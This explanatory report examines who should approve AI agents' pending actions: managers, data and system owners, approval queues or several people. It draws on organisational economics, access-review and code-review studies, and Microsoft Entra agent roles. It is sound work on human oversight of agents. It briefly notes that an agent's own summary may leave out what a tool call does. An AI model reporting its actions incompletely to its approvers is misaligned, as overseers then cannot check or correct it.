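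## What does a manager's approval add?

If requesters can't give the approval themselves, their manager is an obvious alternative, though not always an independent one. The staff directory shows who the manager is, and managers already sign off expenses and holidays. But if the sales manager told the salesperson to get the customer list cleaned up by noon, that instruction led to the merge, and someone else has to approve it.

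An independent manager's approval is useful if the manager can permit something the requester can't, or spot a problem the requester would miss.

### What a manager can and can't judge

Managers can usually commit their department's budget, set its priorities, and direct how their staff use their time and system access. In the merge case, the sales manager can decide who keeps a disputed customer and whether this salesperson should be running bulk jobs at all, neither of which the salesperson can settle alone.

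Managers also know things about their staff that technical colleagues may not. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, describes a company where several people had to confirm or remove employees' access rights. A manager removed the rights of two employees because they had left the company in the past month. A system administrator, who hadn't heard that they were gone, kept four other rights for the same two people. Similarly, a manager might notice that an agent is still following the instructions of someone who has moved to another department.

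Technical effects are harder for a manager to judge. Groll notes that managers may not fully understand what an access right allows, and a pending action can be just as hard to understand. A sales manager may not know how the merge would affect billing.

A manager's authority also tends to be limited to their own department. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) observes that companies very often let divisions make decisions that affect almost only themselves, such as their own purchasing. Central management has traditionally made the decisions that affect the rest of the firm. The sales manager can therefore approve the merge for sales, but not for finance.

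The approval request should therefore contain a question the manager can answer. "Should we spend €12,000 with this supplier this quarter?" is a reasonable question for the person who controls the budget. A list of the values that an agent will send to the ordering system is unsuitable unless it also shows the supplier and the price in a form the manager can recognise.

### Line managers and senior specialists

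Companies sometimes ask for "senior approval" without saying what kind of seniority they mean. A *line manager* directs an employee's work and usually controls a budget. A *senior specialist* knows more about the work but may have no staff or budget.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives an example of a specialist's check in *Effective User Access Reviews*. A developer writes and tests code but isn't allowed to move it to the next environment. A lead, who isn't allowed to write the code, verifies it and the test results before moving it. This check depends on the lead being able to read code, which a head of department may never have learned to do. The sign-off by senior engineers that Amazon reportedly planned would also have been a specialist's check.

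The difference matters when software chooses the approver. A staff directory records who reports to whom, so a lookup for "the requester's manager" returns a line manager. If the company wants someone who can recognise a faulty database operation, it has to keep a separate list of people with that skill. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that such expertise is worth the effort of keeping the list. But a specialist who finds a €12,000 order technically sound still can't authorise the spending, so some actions need approval from both a specialist and a line manager.

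### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate's proposals. But a boss who knows much less than the subordinate will usually accept them for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate who are choosing among several possible projects. At first neither knows what the projects are worth. Each can make an effort to find out, and either learns everything or learns nothing. The superior's expected payoff is

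E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where:

- **B** is the value to the superior of the project that the superior would choose with full information;
- **E** is the probability that the superior becomes informed;
- **e** is the probability that the subordinate becomes informed and so has a project to propose;
- **α** (alpha), a number above 0 and up to 1, is the share of B that the superior can expect if the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead, so it measures how well their interests match;
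- **g(E)** is the cost to the superior of becoming informed with probability E, mainly time and effort.

An informed superior chooses the best project and gets B. An uninformed superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is one, and gets αB on average. If neither is informed, nothing happens and the payoff is zero.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, so this section extends their model to an AI agent's pending actions. Here the salesperson and the agent together are the subordinate, and the sales manager is the superior. Suppose B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. If the company approved every proposal automatically, it would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 on average. With the manager as approver, it would get 100E + 72(1 − E), or 72 + 28E, before subtracting the cost of looking.

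The manager's approval therefore adds 28E, where E is the probability that the manager is informed. With the same formal authority, a manager who is informed half the time adds 14, while one who is informed 5% of the time adds only 1.4. In the second case, the company would do better with automatic approval if the manager's time costs more than 1.4.

#### Why busy managers approve without looking

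Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with more subordinates has less attention for each, and so approves more poor proposals. Suppose a manager has an hour a day for approvals and needs 12 minutes to understand a request, which is enough time for five. With ten requests a day, the manager can understand half of them, and each approval adds 14 on average. With 100 requests a day, the manager can understand 5%, and each approval adds 1.4. The daily total is 140 either way, because it depends on how many requests the manager understands. The extra 90 requests add only clicks and delays.

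The manager could get more from the same hour by reviewing the five requests with the most at stake. A company can make that choice in advance by sending managers only large or unusual actions and giving standing permission for the rest. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping. A superior who openly leaves small matters to subordinates has deliberately given up control over them, and everyone knows who is deciding.

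Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the superior can start investigating only once a proposal arrives, and every day of delay reduces the profit. The superior investigates less thoroughly when the project has less time left to earn money, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough does best not to check at all. A sales manager who receives the merge request at 11:30, with the list due at noon, is in a similar position.

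Managers also have less reason to review requests as agents improve. If the agent always has a proposal and α rises to 0.95, automatic approval yields 95, and even a perfectly informed manager can add only 5. A manager who stops reading a reliable agent's requests may be using time sensibly, as long as the occasional bad proposal is merely less useful than the best one.

#### When refusing is the only option

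The figure of 28 is high for an approval step because it assumes that an informed manager can find a good project even when the salesperson and the agent have proposed nothing. An approver normally starts looking only after receiving a request. Aghion and Tirole also give a formula for this case. With the same numbers, the manager's contribution falls from 28E to 18E, which is 9 if the manager is informed half the time and 0.9 if the manager is informed 5% of the time.

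Even this assumes that the manager can replace a poor proposal with a better one. In the simplest version of the model, a proposal that doesn't suit the superior is worth zero, the same as doing nothing, so refusing it gains nothing. A manager who could only approve or refuse would add no value there, however well informed. The manager needs a way to send the merge back with a change, such as leaving out the disputed customers.

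Refusal becomes valuable in itself when an action can do harm. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an uninformed superior approves the subordinate's proposal because it is never worse than doing nothing on average. Deleting customer records or paying a stranger can be much worse than doing nothing. Suppose 99 out of 100 merges bring a benefit of 100 and one causes a loss of 20,000. Approving without looking then yields 99 − 200 = −101 per merge on average. At these odds, an uninformed manager should refuse or find out more once the possible loss exceeds 9,900.

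A manager can find out more without studying the whole request. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one project would cause a loss and the subordinate can prove which projects are safe. The superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful one. Similarly, a sales manager who knows little about databases can insist on seeing a billing report that lists any unpaid invoices in the 1,200 records. The manager has to be able to verify the evidence, so the agent's claim that it has checked the invoices wouldn't be enough.

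### What happens when managers review access rights

No published study appears to have measured how managers decide on AI agents' pending actions. The closest evidence comes from *access reviews*, in which companies periodically ask managers and others to confirm that employees still need their access to systems. The reviewer goes through a long list of technical permissions and keeps or removes each one. Unlike approvals of pending actions, these reviews concern permissions employees already have, and usually nobody is waiting for an answer before they can continue work. Removing a permission can also interrupt a colleague's work, while refusing a pending action normally leaves things as they were.

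#### Reviews in real companies

Groll includes a study, first published in 2021, of one quarterly review of permissions at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions, about 84 each on average. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2%, and left 4.8% undecided.

The low removal rate could mean that nearly all the permissions were correct. Schira (2018) points out in *Rethinking User Access Certifications* that a low rate can indicate either very good controls or tired reviewers. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) favour the second explanation in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*. They asked ten experts in managing access rights what percentage of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%. At that rate, the company's reviewers should have removed about 16,000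 permissions, but they removed 887.

That comparison is suggestive, but the experts were estimating from experience and weren't describing this company. Six were consultants, three worked in-house and one was an engineer, and all were based in Germany. None took part as an ordinary department head with a list to review.

Interviews help explain why reviews go badly. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) identified five difficulties: the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error, and exceptional cases. They concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the company's access policy. Jaferian's related thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, draws on interviews with 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49. These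 people know how companies run reviews, but they can describe managers' reasons only as observers.

For the master's thesis *User Resistance to the Access Review Component of SailPoint IdentityIQ by Managers*, Mudzunga (2022) interviewed managers at one South African bank, where some managers weren't doing the access reviews in the bank's software. Some feared making a mistake or found the software hard to use. Others saw no value in the reviews or no consequences for skipping them. Mudzunga didn't set out to generalise from one bank, but the thesis shows that managers can fail as approvers by not answering at all, as well as by approving everything.

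#### Attempts to help reviewers decide

Better software makes reviewing faster, but its benefits for accuracy are less clear. Jaferian and colleagues compared their review screen, AuthzMap, with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap improved efficiency in five of seven tasks. It improved accuracy in one task and reduced it in another. Jaferian's thesis reports 430 participants and mentions only the improvement in accuracy. The summaries of the paper and the thesis don't identify the participants as managers, so the results are better evidence about screen design than about who should approve.

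Baumer and colleagues tested whether a preselected answer would help. They recruited 102 people at a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, and offered them a chance to win a €100 gift card. Each participant played the manager of an invented marketing department with three teams and reviewed 160 permissions, half of which were excessive. A one-page description of the teams' work contained enough information to decide every case correctly, though this took some thought.

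The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 34. One group saw no preselected answers, another saw "accept" preselected for every permission, and the last saw "reject". Everyone could change the answers.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions removed (80 were excessive) | Share of kept permissions that were excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 min | 67.5 | 21.0% |
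| Accept | 19 min | 66.1 | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 min | 77.2 | 22.9% |

Nearly everyone improved the list of permissions, but about a fifth of those they kept were still excessive. Preselecting "reject" led people to remove more permissions, although the differences in accuracy between the groups weren't statistically significant. An approval screen that preselects "refuse" might therefore make a manager more cautious, but the manager would probably refuse more good actions as well as bad ones.

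Reviewers were less prone to accept preselected answers without thinking than the ten experts had feared. When Baumer and colleagues looked only at decisions where the preselected answer was wrong, 23.8% of the permissions reviewers kept were excessive, compared with 17.8% where it was right. Most people could overrule bad advice, at least when the facts were on a single page.

The participants spent about eight seconds on each permission. Those who took longer didn't generally do better, but the six who finished in six minutes or less were much less accurate than average. Two participants accepted or rejected everything. Very short decision times could give a company reason to look more closely at someone's approvals, but they wouldn't prove carelessness.

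These students didn't have to worry about upsetting colleagues, and they saw far more bad permissions than a real manager would expect. Real managers would know their staff better than the students knew an invented team, but they would also have a department to run and permissions with less helpful descriptions. The experiment can't show which of these differences would matter more. Two of the researchers worked for Nexis, the company whose review software the experiment used.

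### Does accountability make up for missing knowledge?

A company might accept that its managers can't judge every action and still want their approval, because it makes someone accountable. If the merge goes wrong, the company can check the log to see who approved it. A manager who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to take more care over it.

Having a named approver helps after a failure, since the company knows whom to ask about the decision. It can also affect what people request. Aghion and Tirole note that subordinates may censor themselves when they know that a proposal won't go through. A salesperson who has to explain a merge of 1,200 records to the manager may cut it to the 200 that matter, even if the manager would never have read the list. This effect wouldn't show up in a count of refusals. But it depends on the salesperson believing that the manager might ask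 questions, and the salesperson may stop believing that after 50 instant approvals.

Accountability is less certain to improve the manager's own decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with more at stake puts more effort into becoming informed. Personal responsibility should have a similar effect if the manager can use that effort, for example by reading a clear summary, calling finance, or delaying the action until the next day. But if a manager gets 100 requests a day and has time to understand only five, responsibility won't give them more time. Fear of error was one reason the bank managers in Mudzunga's thesis avoided reviews, so more blame might lead managers to leave more requests unanswered.

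A manager who answers only for mistakes that people notice has a reason to approve. Baumer and colleagues point out that when a reviewer wrongly removes a permission, people notice quickly and the reviewer alone is responsible. A permission that the reviewer wrongly keeps may go unnoticed, and everyone who approved it in earlier reviews shares the blame. The sales manager could face a similar imbalance. The salesperson will complain within the hour if the manager refuses a good merge, but if the manager approves a bad one, invoices may start going astray next month, and finance may never connect them with the approval.

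Pressure to finish can make this worse. One of Baumer and colleagues' experts described companies telling reviewers that their boss would be informed if they missed a 14-day deadline. Such a threat makes people respond, and the quickest response is to approve everything. Another expert's organisation required a written note for every permission under review, and one user typed question marks in every note.

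Accountability is more likely to change decisions if someone later examines a sample of approvals, including those that caused no complaint. Groll's 2021 study shows one way to choose the sample. The researchers built software that flagged permissions other reviewers would probably have removed. Among 36,181 decisions about one large system, it flagged 33. The researchers and experts from two partner companies confirmed that 30 of these were mistakes. The researchers used a strict setting to keep the number of flagged cases small, so the result doesn't show how many mistakes the software missed. The software also needs many similar decisions to learn from. For a rare action like the merge, a colleague would have to review the approval by hand.

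The company should also hold managers responsible in proportion to the control it gives them. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists in the 1990s that directors and parent companies should bear more liability if they oversee fewer activities or subordinates, because they then have more real authority. By the same reasoning, a manager who receives five clear requests a week can fairly answer for each one. If a manager receives hundreds of technical requests, much of the responsibility for a bad approval belongs to whoever designed the approval route.

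The log should also record what the manager decided. For the merge, it could record that the sales manager agreed to interrupt the team's work on Thursday and to combine the listed customers' sales records. If the entry contains only "approved by sales manager", someone in IT might take that as permission to change the billing records too, which the manager had no right to give.

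## When should the owner of the affected data or system approve?

Only finance can permit changes to the billing records, because finance is responsible for them. Likewise, only those who run the customer database can permit changes to it. These owners already have the right to approve changes, and they can delegate that right. For example, finance could let sales merge small batches of billing records without asking.

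Owners also usually know what depends on the resource. The database owner may remember that last year's bulk merge broke the link to the invoicing software and that the repair took two days. The salesperson and the sales manager may never have heard about it. An owner who hears from several teams can also notice that marketing's agent is about to email customers on the same day sales wants to merge their records.

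If invoices go to the wrong addresses, finance staff will spend their week fixing the errors, so they have a stronger reason than the sales manager to read the request closely.

NHI Management Group's practitioner guidance on securing software accounts, *Who should approve just-in-time access requests for agents?*, recommends sending an agent's request for a tool to the tool's owner and a request for data to the data's steward. These can be different people, as when IT runs the merge tool but sales and finance are responsible for the records. Agent platforms usually attach approval rules to tools, so the simplest set-up would send every merge to IT, which can judge whether the tool works but not whether finance still needs the old records.

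### What it costs to ask the owner

An owner may understand the database well but not know why sales wants the merge. Similarly, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), code reviewers' confusion often comes from a missing rationale or unfamiliarity with the code.

Reviewers may want even more background when an AI system did the work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. They cared more about the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI than about the usual signs of authorship, and they were more likely to withhold approval when they remained unsure. These are self-reports, but they suggest that an approval request should name the requester and give the purpose in the requester's own words.

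Even a well-informed owner may refuse too often. Suppose the merge would save sales €100 of work but has a 1% chance of causing €5,000 of damage that finance would have to repair. The expected damage is 0.01 × €5,000 = €50, so the company gains €50 on average by going ahead. Finance gets none of the benefit and bears all the risk, so it loses €50 on average. A head of finance who considers only the department will say no. The requester has the opposite bias. If the possible damage were €20,000, the company would lose €100 on average, but sales would still gain €100.

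When an owner refuses, a company can reduce this bias by asking what would change the owner's answer, such as leaving out customers with unpaid invoices. It can also hold owners responsible for needless refusals and delays, not just for damage. If sales and finance still disagree, someone with authority over both departments has to decide.

Owners of widely used resources also get a lot of requests. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) cites a survey in which developers spent about six hours a week preparing code for review or reviewing other people's code. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that the median time at Microsoft from requesting a review to receiving all necessary sign-offs was about 24 hours. Creatio gives a designated approver at most 24 hours, so about half of the requests would expire if business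 owners took as long as Microsoft's reviewers.

Formally naming owners can add to their workload. In *Automated Code Review Assignments*, Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025) studied CODEOWNERS, a file that lists who is responsible for each part of a GitHub project's code. GitHub then asks those people to review any change to their files. In the year after projects adopted such a file, the named owners did 26% more review work per proposed change than in the year before, and 36% more approving and merging. Total review work per change stayed about the same, so the owners had taken over work that others used to do.

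### An agent's owner and sponsor

A company that looks up "the owner" may find the agent's owner instead of the owner of the affected data or system. Microsoft gives agents their own accounts through Entra Agent ID, part of its identity and access management service. People can have three roles for such an account.

| Role in Entra | Typical holder | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the agent owner) | A developer or IT administrator | Change settings and credentials, add owners and sponsors, and disable, delete or restore the agent |
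| Sponsor (the agent sponsor) | A product manager or team lead | Decide whether the business still needs the agent, request access for it, and disable or delete it |
| Manager | The person the agent reports to in the company hierarchy | Request access for the agent's user account, but not change or delete the agent |

*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that under the September version a sponsor cannot switch a disabled agent back on. A sponsor who disables or deletes an agent by mistake needs an owner or administrator to recover it. Microsoft's earlier documentation conflicted on whether sponsors could re-enable agents.

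Entra requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's business purpose, while owners and managers are optional. If an employee creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor, unless they hold an Agent ID administrator role. The analyst who built the clean-up agent could therefore become its sponsor by default. If the company then sent the agent's pending actions to its sponsor, the analyst would be approving their own requests whenever they used the agent.

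When a sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft transfers the sponsorship to that person's manager. The agent still has an accountable sponsor, but the manager may not know what the agent does.

These roles mainly govern which resources an agent can reach and how long the agent stays in use, and none of them makes anyone responsible for the customer records. An agent can get access through an *access package*, a bundle of permissions that can carry an expiry date. The agent can request a package, its sponsor can request one for it, or an administrator can assign one directly. Microsoft lets the administrator set up one to three approval stages for requests.

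Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package* lists the possible approvers as a named person, a member of a group, the requester's manager, and certain sponsors. Approvers may not approve their own requests. A resource owner is an approver only if the administrator chooses that person or their group.

Approving a package creates a standing permission. Suppose the database owner agrees in January that the agent may edit customer records until June. When the agent proposes the merge in March, it already has access, and the Entra roles don't send the merge to anyone for approval. A company that wants the owner to decide on the merge has to set up that approval step in the agent platform or the database.

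### How software can find the resource owner

Finding the owner is easiest for code. Each rule in a CODEOWNERS file assigns a set of files, such as everything in the "docs" folder, to people or teams, and a project can require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change. How precisely the file identifies an owner depends on its rules. Lulla and colleagues found 645 valid files among GitHub's 10,000 most popular projects. In 244 of them, the only rule covered the entire project, so GitHub would request reviews from the same people for a typo fix in the manual and a change to the login code.

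A company can list its business datasets in a *data catalogue*, which may record an owner for each. Some catalogues also copy an owner's name to related datasets. An *application register* does the same for software systems, and companies often keep it in a configuration management database. Employees usually fill in the owner fields by hand or copy them from other records, according to *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026).

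A lookup for the merge could work like this:

1. The software takes the affected table and record numbers from the agent's tool call, because the agent's own summary may leave something out.
2. It looks up the table in the data catalogue and any connected systems in the application register.
3. It checks that the listed owner still works there and has the right to permit deletions.
4. It excludes anyone who requested or prepared the merge.
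5. If nobody is left, it holds the merge and alerts the person who assigns owners.

Identifying the owner doesn't guarantee that the owner will review a change. Lulla and colleagues picked one recently merged change to an owned file in each of 162 projects. A named owner had reviewed, approved or merged only 40% of these changes. The researchers didn't know which projects required an owner's approval, so the other 60% didn't necessarily break a rule. Still, the finding suggests that notifying the owner may not be enough, and that a company should make the software wait for the owner's response.

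### When the record is missing or out of date

Companies own more cloud resources than anyone can track by hand. The organisation that Gilat and colleagues studied had 73 people in its staff directory and 59,309 cloud resources of kinds that a person or team could own, about 800 per person. It didn't use the standard labels for recording a resource's owner.

Ownership also changes often. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Facebook built to suggest owners for its files, data tables and other software assets. Among about 100,000 scheduled data jobs, the company recorded roughly 10,000 changes of owner in four months, partly because it was cleaning up its records. A correct list of owners could therefore be wrong for thousands of jobs within months.

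An outdated record is harder to notice than a missing one because the software still finds a name. Lulla and colleagues looked up ten owners who weren't among their projects' 100 most frequent contributors. Three of them had written no code, proposed no changes and reviewed nothing in those projects between 2022 and 2024. An approval request to one of these people might go unanswered or be answered by someone who no longer knows the code.

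Software can suggest a replacement by searching work records. Gilat and colleagues at the security company Sola Security built an AI system that searches tickets, code history and activity logs for people connected to a resource. They tested it on 100 cloud resources against a general-purpose coding agent that had no information about the organisation. The same AI model ran both systems and checked the evidence for each suggestion against the organisation's records, confirming 230 links between people and resources.

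Both systems found nearly everyone who was named on a resource or had demonstrably created it. They differed on people who built, changed, ran or were responsible for a resource, or for whatever it supported, but were not named on it. The specialised system found 131 of the 141 links between these people and resources, and the general-purpose agent found 53. The test covered only one organisation and could count only links that at least one of the two systems had found.

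The study examined whom to tell when a security tool finds a problem, not who may permit an action. Tickets and code can show that an engineer has maintained a database for three years and knows it well, but not that the engineer may let sales delete customer records. So when the software suggests a new owner, someone with authority over the resource has to confirm the choice before the new owner approves anything.

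Until then, the action should wait. According to Microsoft's *Approve or deny access requests in entitlement management*, an access request expires if no approver decides in time, and the user has to submit it again. That is safe, but if the approver has left the company, the next request will expire too. Facebook had procedures for passing unowned assets up the hierarchy until somebody took responsibility. A company could do the same for a held merge by sending it to the head of the department that last owned the data, who can decide or appoint someone to do so.

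### When an action affects several owners

The merge needs approval from both the database owner and finance, so each request should state which part of the merge it covers.

NHI Management Group's *Who should approve sensitive access requests in an enterprise workflow?* suggests that when a resource has several owners, whoever bears the operational or compliance risk should approve, preferably as the single accountable approver. A single approver works if finance has agreed to let the database owner decide on its behalf. Otherwise the approver would be accepting a risk for another department, as the sales manager would have done.

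A company also has to decide who counts as affected. Dozens of teams may read the customer database, and if each could block a merge, few merges would go through. One workable rule is to ask for approval from the teams whose data or systems would change, or who would have to repair any damage, and to notify the others.

Software built to find owners may rank people too low when their systems only depend on the affected data. Gilat and colleagues give the highest weight to those who build or run a resource and a low weight to those who only use it or depend on it. This weighting makes sense for finding someone to fix a fault in the database, but in the merge, billing might count only as a user of the customer database even though its invoices could go to the wrong place. An approval route therefore needs a separate record of which systems read which data and who is responsible for each system.

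### Harmless steps with a combined effect

Sometimes the affected owner has no connection to the resources that an agent touches. Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to help the team concentrate on its biggest customers. The agent takes two steps on different days:

- It adds the label "low priority" to 300 customer records. The database owner approves this because the label is easy to remove and changes nothing else.
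- It asks to include customer labels in the nightly data transfer to other systems. The IT team that runs the transfer approves this as a routine change.

The customer support software already has a rule that puts "low priority" customers at the back of the queue, so the next morning 300 customers start waiting longer for help. Each approver owned the resource they were asked about, but neither knew about the rule. Nobody asked the head of support, who knew about it.

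This resembles the cumulative violations that Hossain and colleagues studied, which someone could see only by relating a call to earlier steps. But here the agent's complete history wouldn't have been enough, because the support rule was in a system the agent had never opened. Ahlgren and colleagues describe the same difficulty in software, where the impact of a change depends on everything downstream that it can affect and on who owns those things. They treat tracing such dependencies across code, data and settings as an open research problem.

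A company can still catch some of these cases by asking the head of support to register which customer fields the queue depends on, so that a new transfer of any of those fields triggers a request to the support team. It can also check the agent's whole plan against these records before the first step. Either method would catch the label only if someone had recorded the queue rule.

### Do familiarity and ownership make better reviewers?

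No published study appears to have measured whether resource owners make better decisions about agents' pending actions. The closest evidence comes from code review.

Bosu and colleagues studied five large Microsoft products. They asked seven developers to rate 145 comments that reviewers had made on their code. The researchers classified another 844 comments themselves and trained software to recognise useful ones. The software misclassified about 17% of comments. They then applied it to 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews. The table shows the range across the five products.

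| Reviewer's connection to the change | Share of comments that were useful |
|---|---|
| Had never reviewed the file | 32–37% |
| Had reviewed the file before | 65–71% |
| Had never changed the file | 60–67% |
| Had changed the file before | 63–74% |
| In a different team from the author | 64–69% |
| In the same team as the author | 63–68% |

Having reviewed a file before helped reviewers much more than having changed it. Within each product, reviewers who had changed the file did only 1 to 11 percentage points better than those who hadn't, and those who had changed it ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Working in the author's team made no noticeable difference, which is encouraging for resource owners, who usually work in a different team from the requester.

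Part of the gap between new and experienced reviewers may come from how the researchers defined a useful comment. Authors generally didn't count reviewers' questions as useful, and new reviewers may ask more questions. For a pending action, a question such as "Why does this include closed accounts?" might be the owner's most valuable contribution.

Reviewers also learn quickly. Czerwonka and colleagues found that about 33% of comments were useful when a reviewer first saw a part of the code, and about 67% by the third review. The two papers share an author, Michaela Greiler, and both use Microsoft's data, so they aren't independent evidence. If business approvals work similarly, a deputy could become a competent substitute after handling a few requests alongside the owner.

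*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined code reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system, comparing 516 that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch the defect (odds ratio 1.83, p < 0.001, where a ratio above 1 means better odds). The estimate for having written more of the file was also above 1, but it was too uncertain to show a benefit (1.52, p = 0.44).

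People who had done more reviews of any kind were slightly less likely to catch the defect. They may have been tired or short of time, or security may require skills that people don't learn from ordinary reviewing. Owners who handle requests from the whole company become familiar with the resource, but the volume could also make them careless.

Detection also depended on the type of defect. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which are visible in a line or two, but missed 58 of 66 access control defects, which are often hard to find without understanding how distant parts of a program fit together. An owner who sees only the proposed call might similarly miss problems with a merge that affects connected systems.

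Familiarity is also associated with better results for whole parts of a program. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined six releases of the open-source systems Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of the developers who contributed to a part of the code only reviewed others' changes to it. Parts where more of the contributors had written and reviewed little of the code were more likely to have defects after release, even after the researchers accounted for each part's size and how much it had changed.

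These studies measured people's experience with the code, and official owners may have little of it. In the projects that Lulla and colleagues examined, 79% of the individual owners weren't among the 100 most frequent contributors. Many may have been experienced reviewers, whom that ranking would miss. But the studies of familiarity don't support choosing someone because of their title. If finance is the resource owner, it should give the decision to a colleague who has handled merges before and has the authority to decide.

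All of this evidence is observational. Teams choose reviewers partly for their knowledge, and may give experienced reviewers different changes than they give newcomers. Code reviewers can propose corrections over several rounds before a change takes effect, whereas an approver may only be able to approve or reject a merge that nobody can undo.

The results probably carry over best to recurring changes that an approver can inspect in advance, such as edits to a shared report, a pricing table or the structure of a database. They are less relevant to a payment to an unfamiliar supplier, where the approver has to find out whether the supplier is genuine. For an action the company has never taken, such as giving its customer list to a business partner, nobody will have experience reviewing a similar request, but the resource owner may still be the right person to ask because of their authority.

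## What changes when a queue or several people must approve?

If only the resource owner may approve an action, it has to wait whenever the owner is ill, on holiday or busy. A company can avoid this by sending the request to an approval queue, where any one of several people can decide. It can also require several people to agree, which makes approval harder to get rather than easier.

### How a queue works

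Whoever adds a person to the group gives them the right to approve. If finance lets a group decide on merges, finance should therefore control who joins it.

The group also needs a rule for who answers each request. The simplest is to send the request to everyone and accept the first response. Microsoft's workflow software handles requests for information this way. For approvals, this rule favours the fastest reader, so a member who read only the summary may approve the merge while a colleague is still reading the agent's log.

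A member of an approval queue can claim a request before examining it. The others then know that someone is working on it, and the company knows whom to ask if nothing happens. Claims should expire, or a request could go unanswered because the person who claimed it went home. Members may also claim the easy requests and leave the difficult ones. The company can prevent this by having software assign requests.

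Finally, the company can require a minimum number of approvals from the group, as Frontegg's product allows.

### What a queue gains and loses

A queue covers for absent approvers and lets a company train a few people to handle all requests of one kind. Its members also usually know the requester less well than a manager or close colleague does, and an approver who has never met the salesperson has less to lose by refusing the merge.

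But that person also depends more on the request to explain why the salesperson wants it.

Members of a specialist queue tend to know more about the affected resource than members of a general one. Suppose a company has 12 large merges a year. In a queue of three people from finance and the database team, each person would handle about four a year. In a general IT queue of 40, each would handle one about every three years. Code reviewers at Microsoft became much more useful by their third review of the same code, but most members of the general queue would never handle a third merge.

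When an agent asks for approval in a chat channel, anyone who can post there can answer, unlike in a queue limited to eligible approvers. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset gave both answers, but wasn't the agent's owner. A company can still use chat to notify a queue if the software accepts answers only from eligible members.

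One faulty agent can also fill a queue that everyone shares. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether developers' toolkits limit how many requests an agent can have waiting. None of the seven toolkits they could measure did, and in five of them a single model step produced 20 requests.

### Experiments on sharing a check

People often put less effort into a task they share than into one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek examined how social loafing affects a second check. Participants in two experiments checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Some checked it alone and others had a partner. Some of those with a partner expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, while others expected feedback on their own performance.

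In Cymek's study, people who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback checked less and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback each did about as well as someone working alone, so together they found more failures than one person did.

An earlier experiment shows how much checking can drop when two people share the task. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. While ordering chemicals and changing coolant, they could check 144 decisions by an automated system, using two clicks per check. One group believed they alone were responsible for these checks. The others believed the person at the next workstation was checking the same decisions,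 but couldn't see that person's results.

| Who checked | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 (78%) |
| Each member of a pair | 84.6 (59%) |
| Either member of a pair | 125.0 (87%) |

If both partners had worked independently and as hard as people working alone, they would have covered 1 − (1 − 0.78)² = 95% of the decisions. They covered 87%, which wasn't statistically significantly more than one person covered (p = 0.18), though a larger study might have confirmed a small advantage. The automated system never made a mistake, so this experiment measured effort, not how many errors people caught.

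The two groups didn't differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt. A company therefore can't rely on approvers to report when they start leaving the work to each other. It can follow the 2018 result and give each approver feedback on a sample of their own decisions.

Adding still more people may not help. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. In that calculation, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually become less reliable. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, similarly concludes from an economic model that adding people can make a system less reliable because they rely on one another's effort.

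#### Naming one person

In a queue, each member may also assume that someone else will pick up the request. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment on this problem at Meta, where programmers can ask a whole team to review a change. The company split 12,500 programmers into two equal groups. In one group, whenever a programmer asked only a team, the software also named one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it ranked as most suitable.

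In an experiment, naming a specific reviewer cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers didn't spend significantly less time examining each change, so there was no sign that they were rushing, but the experiment didn't measure how many defects they found. Still, naming one member of a queue for each request takes little effort, and the others can still substitute.

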